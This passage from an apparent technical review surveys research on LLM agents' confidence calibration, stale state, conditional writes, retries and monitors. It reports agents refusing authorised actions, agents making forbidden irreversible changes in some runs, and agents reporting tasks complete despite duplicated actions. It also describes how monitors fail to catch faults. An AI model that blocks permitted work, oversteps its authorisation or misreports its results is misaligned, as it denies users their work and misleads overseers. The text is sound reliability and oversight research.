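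Results on command-line tasks offer some further support. Agents changed direction less often on these tasks, and the AUROC halfway through was between 0.66 and 0.78 for the three models tested. Li and colleagues suggest that commands leave lasting changes, which make it harder to abandon an approach and start again.

The final estimates were much more informative than the reviews in Kaddour and colleagues' study. One possible reason is that each agent judged its own attempt with access to everything it had seen, while the reviewer was a fresh copy reading code it hadn't written. The models and tasks also differed, so comparing the two studies doesn't show whether late estimates are generally better.

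### Training on real outcomes

Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, described a way to train the small model Qwen2.5-7B to estimate its chance of success with every action. Once an attempt ended, each estimate $c$ earned a reward of

$$1-(c-Y)^2,$$

where $Y$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure. If the true chance of success is $p$, the average reward is $1-p(1-p)-(c-p)^2$. This is highest when $c=p$, so the model loses reward by exaggerating in either direction.

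In ALFWorld, a text-based game of household tasks, training reduced the ECE from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the version of the reward. Much of the reduction came from learning that success was rare. Average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%, while only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful attempts. Ranking also improved, as the AUROC over the first three steps rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79.

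Most of the gain came from recognising which tasks the agent tended to fail. When Hathidara compared attempts at the same task, training made no clear difference in ALFWorld, though it helped in the first few steps of another text game, TextWorld. For stale state, this comparison within a task matters most. Deleting archive-7 was safe before a colleague attached it and destructive afterwards. An agent that has learned only how often it fails at deletions would give the same estimate both times.

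Lin and colleagues show that an agent can be calibrated on each step and still be miscalibrated on the whole task, because its errors are related. Errors that arise from the same stale fact, for example, tend to coincide. If two steps are each right 90% of the time, both are right 81% of the time when errors are independent, but 90% of the time when they always coincide. Training on the final outcome does avoid this problem.

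### Estimates from inside the model

A model also computes long lists of numbers internally as it produces text, and these may contain information missing from its stated confidence. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026) tested two ways to use them. One averages the internal numbers at the points where the agent acts, reduces them to 64 values and fits a simple formula to predict success. The other measures how the numbers shift between reasoning, action and feedback.

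They tried both on three open models, with 6.7 to 14 billion parameters, and three kinds of task: shell commands, database queries and Python programs. One of the two methods had the highest AUROC in all nine combinations. The first method's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, but its ECE was often no better than that of estimates based on the probabilities the model gave to its own words. For DeepSeek's model on Python, those simpler estimates were almost perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.002 against 0.040 for the first method, but they were nearly useless for picking out failures, with an AUROC of only 0.52 against 0.78.

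Neither Hathidara nor Mammen and colleagues describe any change to the environment that the agent did not make. Hathidara's games partly test hidden state, because they hide some facts until the agent looks for them, but the estimates concern only whether the agent will finish the task.

If someone attaches archive-7 after the agent's last read, the text the model receives stays the same, and so do its internal numbers, apart from any randomness in how it writes. No probe of those numbers can therefore detect the change. Lin and colleagues make the general point that introspection can't measure uncertainty that comes from tools and changing environments. A probe could still learn from past cases that readings of that age are wrong 45% of the time. It would then be calibrated, but its AUROC among readings of the same age would be 0.5.

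### Confidence about a task and confidence about unseen state

Estimates of whether a whole task succeeds can be wrong for several reasons. In the dark-mode task, the agent needed a name that it couldn't look up, which is a case of hidden state. In another of Kaddour and colleagues' tasks, a reviewer estimated an 85% chance that a one-line change adding a field to search results would work. The reviewer that looked for bugs noticed that another part of the program would discard the field, and estimated 25%. The first reviewer could have read that code too, so hidden state didn't cause its overconfidence. A study that records only whether each change worked doesn't separate these two kinds of error.

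An agent can also be too sure of its programming ability while correctly judging how likely a file is to have changed. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) similarly distinguishes calibration on individual questions from a calibrated belief about a hidden environment over many steps. The whole-task studies therefore make overconfidence about unseen state plausible, but they don't measure it.

An experiment could measure an agent's confidence in its information separately from its confidence in its ability, using a task that the agent almost always completes when its information is current. The agent might read that a volume is unattached, do other work for 30 simulated minutes and then have to decide whether to delete the volume. In a random 45% of runs, software attaches the volume during those 30 minutes without notifying the agent. Just before the decision, the researcher asks the agent how likely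 it is that the volume is still unattached and, if it is, how likely the agent is to delete it correctly.

An agent that knows the rate of change should answer 55% to the first question. If it answers 95%, it is overconfident about state, and a lack of skill can't be the reason. In a second set of runs, nothing in the environment can change, but the task is much harder. If the agent is overconfident only in those runs, it is overconfident about its own ability. Some runs should leave out the questions, because being asked might prompt the agent to check. The researcher should also record whether the agent reads the listing again, because actions don't always follow beliefs. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports that models did not fully act on information about a hidden variable that was present in their internal representations.

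### A hidden piece that can move

The closest published test is a chess experiment, *Confident at the moment of action* (Joshi, 2026). It used a variant in which the piece that must be captured, called the Regent, need not be the king. A player can secretly transfer the role to another piece from the fourth turn, and again 15 moves after each transfer. On every turn, the model chose a move and gave probabilities for where the opponent's Regent was. The software recorded the true position, so Joshi could score these probabilities separately from the result of the game.

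The main model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, played 80 games. It captured a piece 62 times after giving at least a 50% chance that the piece was the Regent, and it was right once. A calibrated model would have been right at least about 31 times. In another game, the model won by capturing the Regent on a square to which it had given no probability, so a test that counted only wins would have recorded a success.

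None of the predictors that Joshi tried did reliably better than spreading the probability evenly over the opponent's remaining pieces, so the model could not be expected to find the Regent reliably. But the model could have spread its probability evenly too. At the moment of capture, the even spread had a Brier score (the average squared gap between the probability and the truth, where lower is better) of 0.020, against 0.145 for the model. The difficulty of the game therefore does not explain why the model was so sure it had located the Regent.

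Captured pieces are also unrepresentative, because a piece that is easy to take is less likely to be the Regent. This bias can't explain everything, since over all turns the model's probabilities were worse than an even spread once transfers were possible.

The choice of model is a more serious problem. A separate benchmark had ranked the model worst-calibrated of 15, so it may be overconfident about everything. Joshi replies that such a model would do badly everywhere, whereas about 99% of this one's excess error came from these high-confidence captures. But because the errors are squared, a wrong guess at 90% adds 0.81 to the total while a wrong guess at 10% adds only 0.01, so any overconfident model would probably show the same pattern. Three other models, one of them tested at two settings, were right in 14% to 50% of such captures, but each sample contained only 8 to 24 captures.

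Joshi's experiment shows severe overconfidence about unseen, changing state in one inexpensive model. Joshi did not ask the models how likely they were to win, so the experiment can't show whether that model was any better at judging its overall chances.

Two other studies use parts of this design. Song and Cai (2026), in *Ask the World Before Acting*, built simulated worlds in which objects move and doors lock without the agent acting. Their agent, based on GPT-4o mini, kept a confidence level for each stored fact and an estimate of the time since it last checked that fact. Song and Cai compared the stored facts with the true state, but they mainly measured how many were right at the end, not whether the agent's confidence was justified.

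Singh, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-BRACE*, trained two small models to label their claims about a text game, with labels ranging from "confirmed" to "unknown". The Brier score improved from 0.40 to 0.28 during a game as the agent saw more. On the usual scale, 0.28 is still worse than the 0.25 that would result from giving every claim a 50% chance.

### Whether an unsure agent should stop

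Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian argue that agents should be able to abstain, or hold back the next action until someone supplies what is missing. Current tests discourage this. In WebArena, a test of web browsing, an agent that spends extra steps on checking may reach the step limit and score zero. Some graders of web agents also give an agent that abstains the same zero as one that leaks a user's credit card details.

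An agent can gain from abstaining even when it is overconfident, as the ten tasks from earlier show. Suppose each failure is a loss of 100, and referring a task to a person is a loss of 30 but prevents the failure. Attempting every task loses 600, and referring every task loses 300. An agent that trusts its own estimates refers a task when its confidence is below 70%. It therefore refers the five tasks at 60% and fails one of the others, for a total loss of 250.

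If each referral adds 50 to the loss, the agent should refer tasks it gives less than a 50% chance of success. Its lowest estimate is 60%, so it refers none and loses 600. Referring those same five tasks would have reduced the loss to 350. A harness with records of past results could correct this by treating the agent's "60%" as close to zero. No such correction can help if the agent's estimates don't separate the tasks it is more likely to complete from the rest, because the harness can then only refer everything or nothing.

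The confidence studies give some support to the objection that real agents allowed to abstain may stop at the wrong moments. In ordinary reviews after the work was done, Kaddour and colleagues' models reported at least 70% confidence in 72% of the failed changes, so a rule that accepted changes at that level would have let most failures through. In the web searches, if every attempt with confidence below 80% at the halfway point had been stopped, 68% of those stopped would have been failures, only slightly above the 62% average failure rate for that comparison. At completion, 95% of the attempts below the same threshold were failures, but they made up only 46% of all failures. Low confidence at completion still helps if the agent has only read web pages, because it can start again, but it comes too late if the agent has deleted a volume.

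In Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian's own trial, agents also made the opposite mistake of blocking actions that the user had authorised. They gave seven models 120 simulated scenarios in which the agent should have paused and 24 in which the user had clearly authorised the action. With no instructions about pausing, Claude Opus 4.6 blocked 62% of the hazardous actions but also about 70% of the authorised ones. An instruction to pause raised GPT-4o's rate of blocking hazardous actions from 53% to 83%, but reduced the number of authorised tasks it completed from 19 of 24 (79%) to 1 (4%). The same instruction improved both figures for GPT-5.4-mini and two Gemini models. Only 24 of the hazardous scenarios involved state that the agent could not confirm. The rest lacked an input or an authorisation.

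Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian propose pausing the agent when a specific requirement is unmet, however confident the model is. Ordinary code can calculate that a listing is 30 minutes old, for example, even if the model is certain that nothing has changed. But someone must decide in advance which facts each action depends on. A rule that checks only whether archive-7 is attached would still let the agent delete the tax records.

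## Trials of checks made before and after each write

Agents' confidence is a poor guide to when they should check, so several groups have tested ordinary code that checks every write. Some of these checks run before the write and others after it. Only a check that is part of the write itself leaves no gap between checking and writing.

### Writing only if a fact still holds

A conditional write is a request that carries a fact it relies on, such as a record's version number. The database refuses the request if that fact has changed. Suppose the storage service raises a volume's version number with every change, and archive-7 is at version 17 when the agent reads it. The harness could then handle the deletion like this:

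```
record, version = read("archive-7")          # version is 17
if model_decides(record) == "delete":
    result = delete("archive-7", only_if_version = version)
    if result == "refused":
        read archive-7 again and let the model reconsider
```

If a colleague attaches the volume while the model is reasoning, the version becomes 18 and the service refuses the deletion. A separate re-read looks similar but is weaker:

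```
if read("archive-7").version == version:
    # a colleague can still attach archive-7 here
    delete("archive-7")
```

The service carries out a conditional write as a single step, so no other program can change the volume between the comparison and the deletion. When the re-read is a separate request, the deletion goes ahead even if the volume has changed since the re-read.

This is optimistic concurrency control applied to a single write, and many systems already offer it. Processors have a compare-and-swap instruction, which replaces a stored value only if it still equals an expected one. On the web, a server can label each version of a document with a tag. To change the document, a program sends the tag back in an "If-Match" header, and the server rejects the change if the tag is out of date. Kubernetes, a system for running services on a cluster, uses its resourceVersion field in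 the same way. In the AWS outage, a condition inside the write, such as "only if the plan in force is older than this one", would have stopped the slow Enactor.

Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, compared re-reading before a write with conditional writes on 16 PostgreSQL operations, such as restarting a job, deleting a file or granting someone access. A second program changed the data at a moment the researchers chose. When it made a harmful change between the re-read and the write, the wrong write went through in all 1,600 trials, as it did with no check. The conditional writes let none through.

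When the changes came at random times, however, re-reading just before the write allowed wrong writes in at most 0.2% of attempts, because the gap between the re-read and the write was so short. A re-read is therefore still worthwhile if a service doesn't offer conditional writes.

### When a stale reading is harmless

Suppose an agent is about to promote a snapshot, which means making a saved copy of data the official one. It reads that the snapshot is intact, has passed validation, has not yet been promoted and may be promoted under the current policy. The record is at version 17. Before the agent acts, an audit program adds an entry and the version becomes 18. The agent's reading is now stale, but everything the promotion depends on is still true, so the promotion is as safe as before.

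If the snapshot had instead failed a new validation, the version would also have become 18, and promoting it would have been a mistake. A version number alone can't distinguish these cases. The database can do so if the request states the actual conditions:

```
promote the snapshot
only if validation = passed
    and promoted = false
    and policy = allowed
    and integrity = ok
```

Zheng and colleagues tested three rules for refusing a write, along with the re-read and no check. The table shows the results when a change arrived at the worst moment.

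| Rule | Wrong writes let through after a harmful change | Writes blocked after a harmless change |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 100% | 0% |
| Separate re-read | 100% | 0% |
| Refuse after any change in the system | 0% | 100% |
| Refuse if the record the agent read has changed | 0% | 80% |
| Refuse only if a needed condition fails | 0% | 0% |

The 80% comes from the researchers' choice of cases. Of the 1,600 harmless changes, 1,280 raised the record's version and 320 affected only other data. The version rule blocked every write in the first group and none in the second. The same researchers wrote both the conditions and the changes that violated them, so the zeros in the last row show only that the method works when the conditions are complete.

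How often the version rule blocks harmless writes depends on how busy the system is. In a test where 16 other programs kept changing records, the rule blocked 4.8% of all attempts unnecessarily when a tenth of the changes were harmless, and 45.5% when seven tenths were. Each refusal makes the agent repeat some of its reasoning, as with optimistic control. The checks took well under a millisecond.

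The harness, not the model, should supply the version number. When Zheng and colleagues used the number the model wrote in its request, 4.9% of decisions led to wrong writes. In 43.7% of its requests, one small model, Phi-4-mini, gave a different version from the one it had seen. If it gave 18 after reading 17, and a harmful change then raised the record's version to 18, the check passed. When the harness supplied the version it had recorded at the time of the read, no wrong writes got through.

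A refusal also has to give the model enough information to keep it from trying the same write again. After a harmful change, agents told only that the version had changed, and given a possibly outdated copy of the record, repeated the unsafe write 48.2% of the time. When they were given the true current state, the rate fell to 26.6%. It fell to 5.2% when they were also told that a required condition had failed, and to 1.6% when they were told which condition. The database would have refused these repeats too, but each one takes time. All of these models were fairly small and open, so stronger ones may need less explanation.

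Conditions also allow for responses other than yes and no. Lyu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts*, describe an agent that proposes an £80 refund when its limit is £100, then waits for approval. Their system, ATR, responds differently to each change that might happen in the meantime:

| Change while the refund is waiting | Response |
|---|---|
| The customer's display name changes | Update the name and proceed |
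| The limit falls to £90 | Proceed |
| The product turns out not to be defective | Reconsider the refund |
| The limit falls to £50 | Block the refund |
| Another worker issues the refund | Block the refund |

A rule that restarted the agent after any version change would have discarded its work in all five cases. ATR gave the intended response in all 210,000 runs, but these runs repeated only 15 different cases. The correct rules were supplied in advance, and no language model was involved.

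### Checking commands and edits before they run

Some requests contain mistakes that code can find without knowing what the agent is trying to achieve. Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, tested this on 9,930 shell commands, four fifths of them deliberately invalid. One check asked whether the command's syntax was valid, and another whether the program it named was installed. Together they caught every error of these two kinds and never rejected a valid command. (On a real system, the program check can miss shortcuts that a user has defined.)

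Checking a command's options was less exact, because the software had to extract the valid options from each program's help pages. The check caught 91.6% of invalid options but also flagged 10% of valid commands, or 7% when it ignored one ambiguous type of option. Althoubi suggests that the exact checks should block a command and the option check should only give a warning.

These checks help less with hidden state than their accuracy suggests. Even without a check, a command that names a missing program would normally fail with an error that the agent could read and recover from. The results for code edits are more relevant, because a wrong edit may produce no error.

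If an agent reads a file and decides to replace lines 40 to 52, but someone adds a line near the top before the edit arrives, the edit replaces the wrong lines. In Althoubi's tests on 640 edits to Python files, shifting the text by one line caused edits that used line numbers to silently damage 99.1% of files. Edits that located their target by function name replaced a different function with the same name 12.7% of the time, even when nothing had moved.

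An edit can instead quote the text it is meant to replace, and the software rejects the edit if that text no longer appears in the file. The quotation acts much like the condition in a conditional write. When the software required an exact and unique match, these edits never silently damaged a file, but they succeeded on only 17.6% of files that had been re-indented or had lines moved. Allowing approximate matches raised this to 97.7%, and the other 2.3% were applied in the wrong place. For edits with several separate parts, approximate matching put 39% in the wrong place. Althoubi's own method accepts an approximate match only if it is close and clearly better than the next-best one. It made one silent mistake in 8,320 trials, but on altered files it applied only about half of the single-part edits.

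Althoubi's checks establish only that a request can run as written. An edit can match the quoted text and no longer make sense. In the earlier example, the agent that raised a timeout and the agent that raised the retry limit could each have quoted its own line correctly, and the service would still have broken. Likewise, the "terraform destroy" command that deleted DataTalks.Club's database was a valid command to an installed program.

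### Gates that read the database before a write

Code can check the purpose of a write if someone turns the relevant rule into a test on the data. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) did this for the airline tasks in tau2-bench. The airline's tools carry out any properly formed request, even one that company policy forbids. For example, an agent can cancel a non-refundable booking and get a success message.

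The researchers placed four "gates" between the agent and these tools. When an agent asks to cancel a booking, a gate checks the fare, the time of purchase, the insurance and whether the customer has already flown part of the trip. If the policy forbids the cancellation, the gate rejects the request and returns the reason to the agent. The other gates cover baggage, changes to the number of passengers, and writes to records that the agent has not read. The gates only read data and do not use a language model.

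With GPT-4o mini, an inexpensive model from 2024, the success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0% over 250 runs in each condition. In a repeat with new random seeds and three times as many runs, the rate rose from 30.8% to 43.1%. The gates also made the agent more consistent, raising the share of tasks it completed in all five attempts from 8% to 26%.

In one task, a customer gives false information to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. Agents without gates completed this task correctly at most once in 16 attempts, while those with gates did so every time. The gate checks the booking, so what the customer says doesn't affect whether the cancellation is allowed.

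The evidence for stronger models is weaker. GPT-5.2's score rose from 61.2% to 71.6% with the gates, but Reddy and colleagues did not repeat this test, and the 95% interval for the gain runs from 0.4 to 20.8 percentage points. The gates rejected at least one request in 43 of its 250 runs, so this model did still try to make forbidden changes. On three tasks where the gates intervened, it did worse with them than without them. Several stronger models have appeared since, and the study can't show how often they would need such gates.

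All 161 of the cancellation gate's rejections were correct, but only 2 of the baggage gate's 42 were. Reddy and colleagues credit the cancellation gate with nearly all of the improvement, but their test supports this only weakly, because removing that gate from a set of five lowered the success rate by just 2 points. Removing any of the other four raised it.

The explanation sent with each rejection may account for some of the gain. The researchers also didn't test whether repeating the rules more forcefully in the prompt would have worked equally well. Gates didn't improve results on tau2-bench's shop tasks, where the tools already reject forbidden requests.

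This kind of gate re-reads the data in a separate step before the write, so on a live database the data can change between the re-read and the write. The company could prevent this with a conditional write that includes the gate's conditions.

### Retrying without repeating the action

After a write, the most useful check is often whether it took effect. In the earlier bank example, a blind retry after a lost reply risked a double payment. An idempotency key, a unique label that the client attaches to a request, removes this risk if the bank supports it. The bank stores the key with the result, and if the same key arrives again, it returns that result without making another payment. The agent can then retry safely without knowing whether the first request went through.

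If the service doesn't accept keys, the agent can check the postcondition, such as whether the payment appears in the account, and retry only if the postcondition isn't met. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* tested a harness that combines the two methods. When a result is unclear, the harness waits briefly and then runs a read-only check written for that task. If the check shows that the action worked, the harness reports success, and if it shows that the action failed, the harness retries with the original key. If the check is inconclusive, the harness does not retry at that point.

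The study tested one model, Gemini Flash-Lite, on two simulated tasks. In one, the agent had to create a customer's record, activate it and send one welcome message. In the other, it had to record an invoice. Software introduced timeouts, delayed reads, partly completed writes and conflicts at three rates. Each figure in the table is the share of 25 runs in which the agent repeated an action.

| Rate of faults | Customer task, blind retry | Customer task, checked retry | Invoice task, blind retry | Invoice task, checked retry |
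|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 0% | 32% | 0% |
| Medium | 44% | 16% | 52% | 16% |
| High | 72% | 20% | 76% | 20% |

At the high rate, the share of customer tasks completed also rose from 64% to 100%. But the comparison favours the new harness, because the researchers told the other agents to retry without checking and not to use keys. An ordinary agent might have checked without being told.

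In a separate test, repeated actions occurred in about 20% of runs with a version that checked but never retried, 28% with the full method, and 42% with blind retries. Checking therefore seems to account for most of the benefit. The study does not report the added time or tool calls, but the overhead should be small if faults are rare, because the harness adds a wait and a read only when a result is unclear.

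A much larger experiment helps explain the remaining duplicates. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) ran nine recent models through nearly 26,000 simulated episodes involving payments, emails, tickets and similar services, with instructions to perform each action exactly once. When a write succeeded but the reply was lost, the leading models checked before retrying and repeated the action in 0.5% of episodes, compared with 18% for weaker models.

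When the original request was still on its way, the leading models repeated the action in 56% of episodes. They checked, found nothing and sent the request again, and then both requests took effect. As in the bank example, waiting longer before checking helps only if the delay has a known limit. In one of Li's tests, delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, with a median of about nine minutes. Under the distribution Li used, about 13% of requests would still have been on their way after an hour.

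Li then changed the services so that every write accepted a key. Agents attached one in 98% of episodes, and the share of episodes with a duplicate fell from 28% to 4%. All the remaining duplicates occurred because an agent left the key off its first attempt or changed it when retrying. In 90% of all episodes with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task.

A misleading description can also make a model use the wrong key. In *RetryBench*, Liu, Liu and Lu (2026) showed models the correct key alongside an invalid one. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the correct key in only 10 of 40 decisions when the text called the invalid key a "candidate recovery key", but in 39 of 40 when the text called it an "alternative key string". GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra chose correctly every time with both descriptions. As with version numbers, it is safer for the harness to supply the key. When software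 attached a key to every write in Li's tests, agents completed 99% of tasks without a duplicate.

The harness still has to determine which requests count as the same action. *Verified Tool Calls* computes the key from the agent's identity, the action's type and contents, and a rounded time. If a customer deliberately requested two identical payments and their times rounded to the same value, both would get the same key and the bank would make only one.

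### One clean run proves little

*No Task Fails Every Time* (Khurdi, 2026) examined how well testing each task beforehand would work as a substitute for checks during use. Nine models repeatedly attempted 20 tasks in simulated customer service and IT software, for 2,128 runs. After each run, ordinary code compared the whole database with its original contents to find irreversible changes that the task did not permit.

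In one task, the agent had to stop before a change that needed a committee's approval. Claude Opus 4.6 handled this properly in 27 of 32 runs and did damage in the other 5. At that rate, a single test would miss the problem 84% of the time, and it would take 18 runs to have more than a 95% chance of seeing damage at least once. The highest rate of damage for any model on any task was 12 runs in 16.

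A single run missed the danger 80% of the time, averaged over the 13 combinations of model and task that produced damage during development. The average was 57.5% for models that Khurdi had set aside for a later test, but only five combinations involving those models produced damage, fewer than planned.

The database began each run in the same state, so changes in the environment can't explain why one attempt was safe and the next was harmful. The likely cause is randomness in how models produce text. In ordinary use, stale and hidden state would add more variation.

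Khurdi concludes that checks belong at each write, in every run. The study did not test such a check, and its tasks were designed to provoke occasional damage, so the rates don't apply to everyday work. But the argument doesn't depend on the exact rates. If an agent makes a forbidden change in 5 runs out of 32, a correct check will block it in those 5 and not interfere with the other 27, while a test before release can only estimate how often the change will happen.

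### Conditions that nobody wrote down

All these checks work only if someone has identified the right condition and the software can read the facts behind it. Zheng and colleagues tested five dangers that their conditions did not cover. In one, an approval expired after the agent read it. In another, a different program began using a file that the agent was about to delete. The rule that checked only for failed conditions allowed all five wrong writes.

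The cruder version rule blocked three of the five because those changes happened to raise the record's version. It missed the other two because the relevant facts were stored elsewhere in the database. The rule therefore offers some protection against dangers that nobody foresaw, but it also blocks more writes that are harmless. This tradeoff may be worthwhile for a permanent deletion but not for a routine update.

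One of those was the file that another program had begun to use. Zheng and colleagues added a condition that no other program should be using the file. This worked when the other program had already saved its claim, but failed in all 100 trials in which it was still saving the claim when the deletion started. They fixed this by making both programs lock the file's record first. The fix added 0.2 milliseconds to the median deletion time, but required changing the other program as well as the agent's tool.

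Facts held by a separate service are harder to include in a conditional write. In the refund example, the order may be in one system and the agent's £100 limit in another. If a manager lowers the limit just before the write, a conditional write to the order will not fail. The payment system would have to check the limit itself, or the manager's system would have to guarantee that the limit won't change for a short time. Lyu, Ren and colleagues recommend blocking irreversible actions when neither is possible.

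Checks made afterwards can be incomplete too. In Khurdi's approval task, the test supplied with the simulated software read only the fields relevant to the goal. In 21 of the 58 runs with damage, the agent had altered something else, such as a description or a work note, and the test marked all of those runs as successes. Some writes can't be checked afterwards at all. One of the social networks in Li's simulation has no way to list existing posts, so if a request to publish there times out, the agent can't find out whether the post went up.

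## Trials of monitors and of better access to state

Conditions on a write protect only the facts that someone thought to list. Researchers have also tried changing what the agent, or the person responsible for it, can see during a run. Some add a monitor, software that checks tool results or task progress and raises an alarm when something looks wrong. Others give the agent a better record, such as one that gives the probability that each fact is true.

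### Warnings that list other tools

In *Outcome Monitors*, Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026) built a monitor for results that arrive in the normal format but can't be right, such as a negative price. Ordinary code learns its rules from earlier fault-free runs, such as that a price is always positive, that an order's status is always one of five words, or that a start date never falls after an end date. The code keeps a rule only if there were enough examples and all of them obeyed it.

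When a result breaks a rule, the monitor leaves the result in place and adds a note that identifies the rule and lists tools that could do the same step. The agent can follow the note, repeat the call or carry on.

The main test used 80 tasks from ToolMaze, a test set that tampers with tool results without producing an error. Four models from DeepSeek and Qwen attempted each task with and without the monitor. They succeeded in 35 of 320 attempts (10.9%) without it and 90 of 320 (28.1%) with it. A model succeeded only with the monitor in 62 cases and only without it in 7.

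The list of tools seems to account for most of the improvement. In a follow-up, agents that received the warning without the list did no better than agents that received no warning. Restoring the list raised completion by 11.4 percentage points. Naming the exact rule made no detectable difference compared with a general caution, though the test was too small to rule out a moderate difference.

In a simulated shop, the monitor's benefit depended on the type of fault. When the service returned an impossible order status, DeepSeek V4 Flash completed 20 of 50 tasks with the monitor and 6 without it. When the payment did not match the items in the order, the model completed 35 of 50 with or without the monitor. It could usually finish those tasks despite the fault, so a warning was of little use.

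Panthi and Abdelfattah had chosen shop faults that their rules could express. For a harder test, they took eight kinds of fault from a published list of failures in a working agent system, and whoever wrote the faults had not seen the rules. The monitor detected only about 46% of these faults, and agents completed no more tasks than before. With one model, it caught 25 of 30 faults in structured values such as numbers, but only 6 of 27 in ordinary-looking text.

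Stale readings are even harder for this kind of monitor to catch. "Not attached" was a valid status for archive-7 at both 10:00 and 10:06, so a rule that checks whether results look valid would not flag it.

### Withholding numbers that fail a test

*Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* describes a stricter monitor, SilentGuard, for services that ignore part of a search. The harness sends extra searches and checks whether the answers fit together. For any two conditions $A$ and $B$, the counts from a working service must satisfy

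$$N(A \text{ and } B) + N(A \text{ and not } B) = N(A).$$

Suppose 120 samples in a catalogue passed quality control, and 45 of them are tumour samples. When an agent queries the number of tumour samples that passed, a working service returns 45. The harness then queries the number of non-tumour samples that passed (75) and the total that passed (120), and 45 + 75 = 120.

Suppose the documentation gives the wrong name for the sample-type filter, and the service ignores filters it doesn't recognise, so it returns 120 for all three searches. Two of the counts should add up to the third, but 120 + 120 is not 120, so the harness can reject the count even without the correct one to compare it with.

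The harness repeats the search once in case the fault was temporary. If the count fails again, it removes the count from the result and accepts only an answer based on a count that passed. After rejecting two answers, it reports that the count cannot be determined.

In this test, seven open models answered questions about a catalogue of 400 records. The first three columns of figures cover runs with a fault in the service.

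| Protection | Wrong | Right | No count given | Right when there was no fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.0% | 16.4% | 9.6% | 84.9% |
| Outcome Monitors | 72.2% | 16.6% | 11.2% | 86.1% |
| A second model that sees the extra searches and advises | 71.2% | 17.4% | 11.4% | 86.5% |
| SilentGuard | 1.7% | 2.4% | 95.8% | 84.9% |

Outcome Monitors helped little, as its rules fired in only 3.5% of the faulty runs because a wrong count is still an ordinary positive number. The second model flagged 82.4% of the faulty runs, but the agent still reported the suspect count in 77.4% of the flagged runs.

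Stronger models varied in how they responded to a warning. GPT-5.6 Sol gave wrong answers in 89.4% of faulty runs without protection, 11.3% with a warning and none with SilentGuard. GPT-5.6 Luna gave wrong answers in 63.2% of faulty runs with a warning, slightly more than without protection, and 1.4% with SilentGuard. It therefore seems unsafe to let the model decide how to respond, at least when the test proves that something is wrong.

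SilentGuard avoids wrong answers mostly by giving no answer, and it also lost some right ones. The researchers estimate that if a quarter of runs were faulty, unprotected agents would answer 90% of questions and get about 25% of those answers wrong. Agents with SilentGuard would answer 67% of questions and get about 3% of those answers wrong. Fewer answers are worth accepting for fewer errors if the count is used to decide what to delete, but may not be for a rough weekly report.

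The researchers also tried having the harness compute a replacement count in another way. On six new kinds of fault, this returned 79 correct counts and 102 wrong ones, 49 of which it had marked as verified. SilentGuard returned 41 correct counts and 53 wrong ones. All 53 wrong counts came from faults that its test could not detect.

A faulty service can still satisfy the equation. For example, it might match only the beginning of a word, so a search for "tumour" also finds samples labelled "tumour-adjacent". It might then report 60 samples as tumours and 60 as not, which add up to the correct total of 120, although only 45 are tumours. The fault passes because the equation tests only whether the counts are consistent with each other.

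The test can also reject a right answer. If five samples have no recorded type, a service might leave them out of both groups and return 45 and 70, which add up to only 115. The test will also fail if someone adds a sample between the searches.

A changing database can also hide a fault. Another of SilentGuard's tests changes the value in a filter and checks that the count changes, since an ignored filter would give the same count for any value. On iNaturalist, a public database of wildlife sightings, four wrong answers passed this test because the live total had changed slightly between the two searches. The monitor therefore had its own gap between checking a fact and using it.

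### Assumptions with a check at every step

Outcome Monitors and SilentGuard both examine individual results. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (Cao, Deng and Kersting, 2026) tested whether agents can write checks that detect when a whole task has begun to fail. Agents wrote programs to play games, manage a simulated online service or compile a daily report, and improved them over repeated trials. The finished programs then ran without calling a model.

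For some of these programs, the agent had instructions to write down each rule's assumptions, with a check for each one that runs at every step. The researchers then changed the environment, for example by altering what an action did, but kept the task possible. They counted a program as failing if it kept less than half of its earlier score.

The table gives the share of failures for which each method raised no alarm in most runs. The programs came from Codex, running the model gpt-6.1-sol. One comparison method raised an alarm when the number of successes fell below half its usual level. The other learned the normal ranges of many recorded values and raised an alarm when a run's values fell outside those ranges.

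| Task | The program's own checks | Fall in successes | Departure from normal ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest, an arcade game | 52% | 7% | 5% |
| Kangaroo, an arcade game | 55% | 9% | 18% |
| Simulated online service | 64% | 8% | 0% |
| Daily report in AppWorld | 89% | Not available | 61% |
| Craftax, a survival game | 0% | 25% | 0% |

So in four of the five tasks, the checks usually did not fire when the environment changed and the program began to fail. The percentages are uncertain because there were few programs. For Kangaroo, the 95% interval runs from 13% to 91%.

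In one Seaquest program, a check missed a complete failure. The player's submarine rescues divers, and the program checked that reaching a diver added one to the number on board. After the researchers made the divers swim away, the submarine never reached one again, so the check had nothing to test and rescues fell to zero without an alarm. The assumption was still true, but the program also depended on the submarine being able to reach a diver, and nothing checked that.

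The instructions explain much of this result. Outside AppWorld, they had omitted both that the program would run unattended and that an alarm would bring the agent back. When Cao and colleagues added a paragraph explaining that only a broken check would bring the agent back, the share of failures that new Codex programs missed fell from 69% to 6% in Seaquest and from 95% to zero in AppWorld. In Seaquest, the new programs checked that rescues kept happening. In AppWorld, where a program can't check whether its report is right, they compared the answers from independent calls. Three open models given the same paragraph in AppWorld still missed between 84% and 100% of failures.

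A missed alarm matters most when the agent could have fixed the problem. The researchers called Codex back after every failure without telling it what had changed. Codex repaired 69 of the 77 failures that had raised no alarm in Seaquest, and all 92 such failures in the simulated service and AppWorld.

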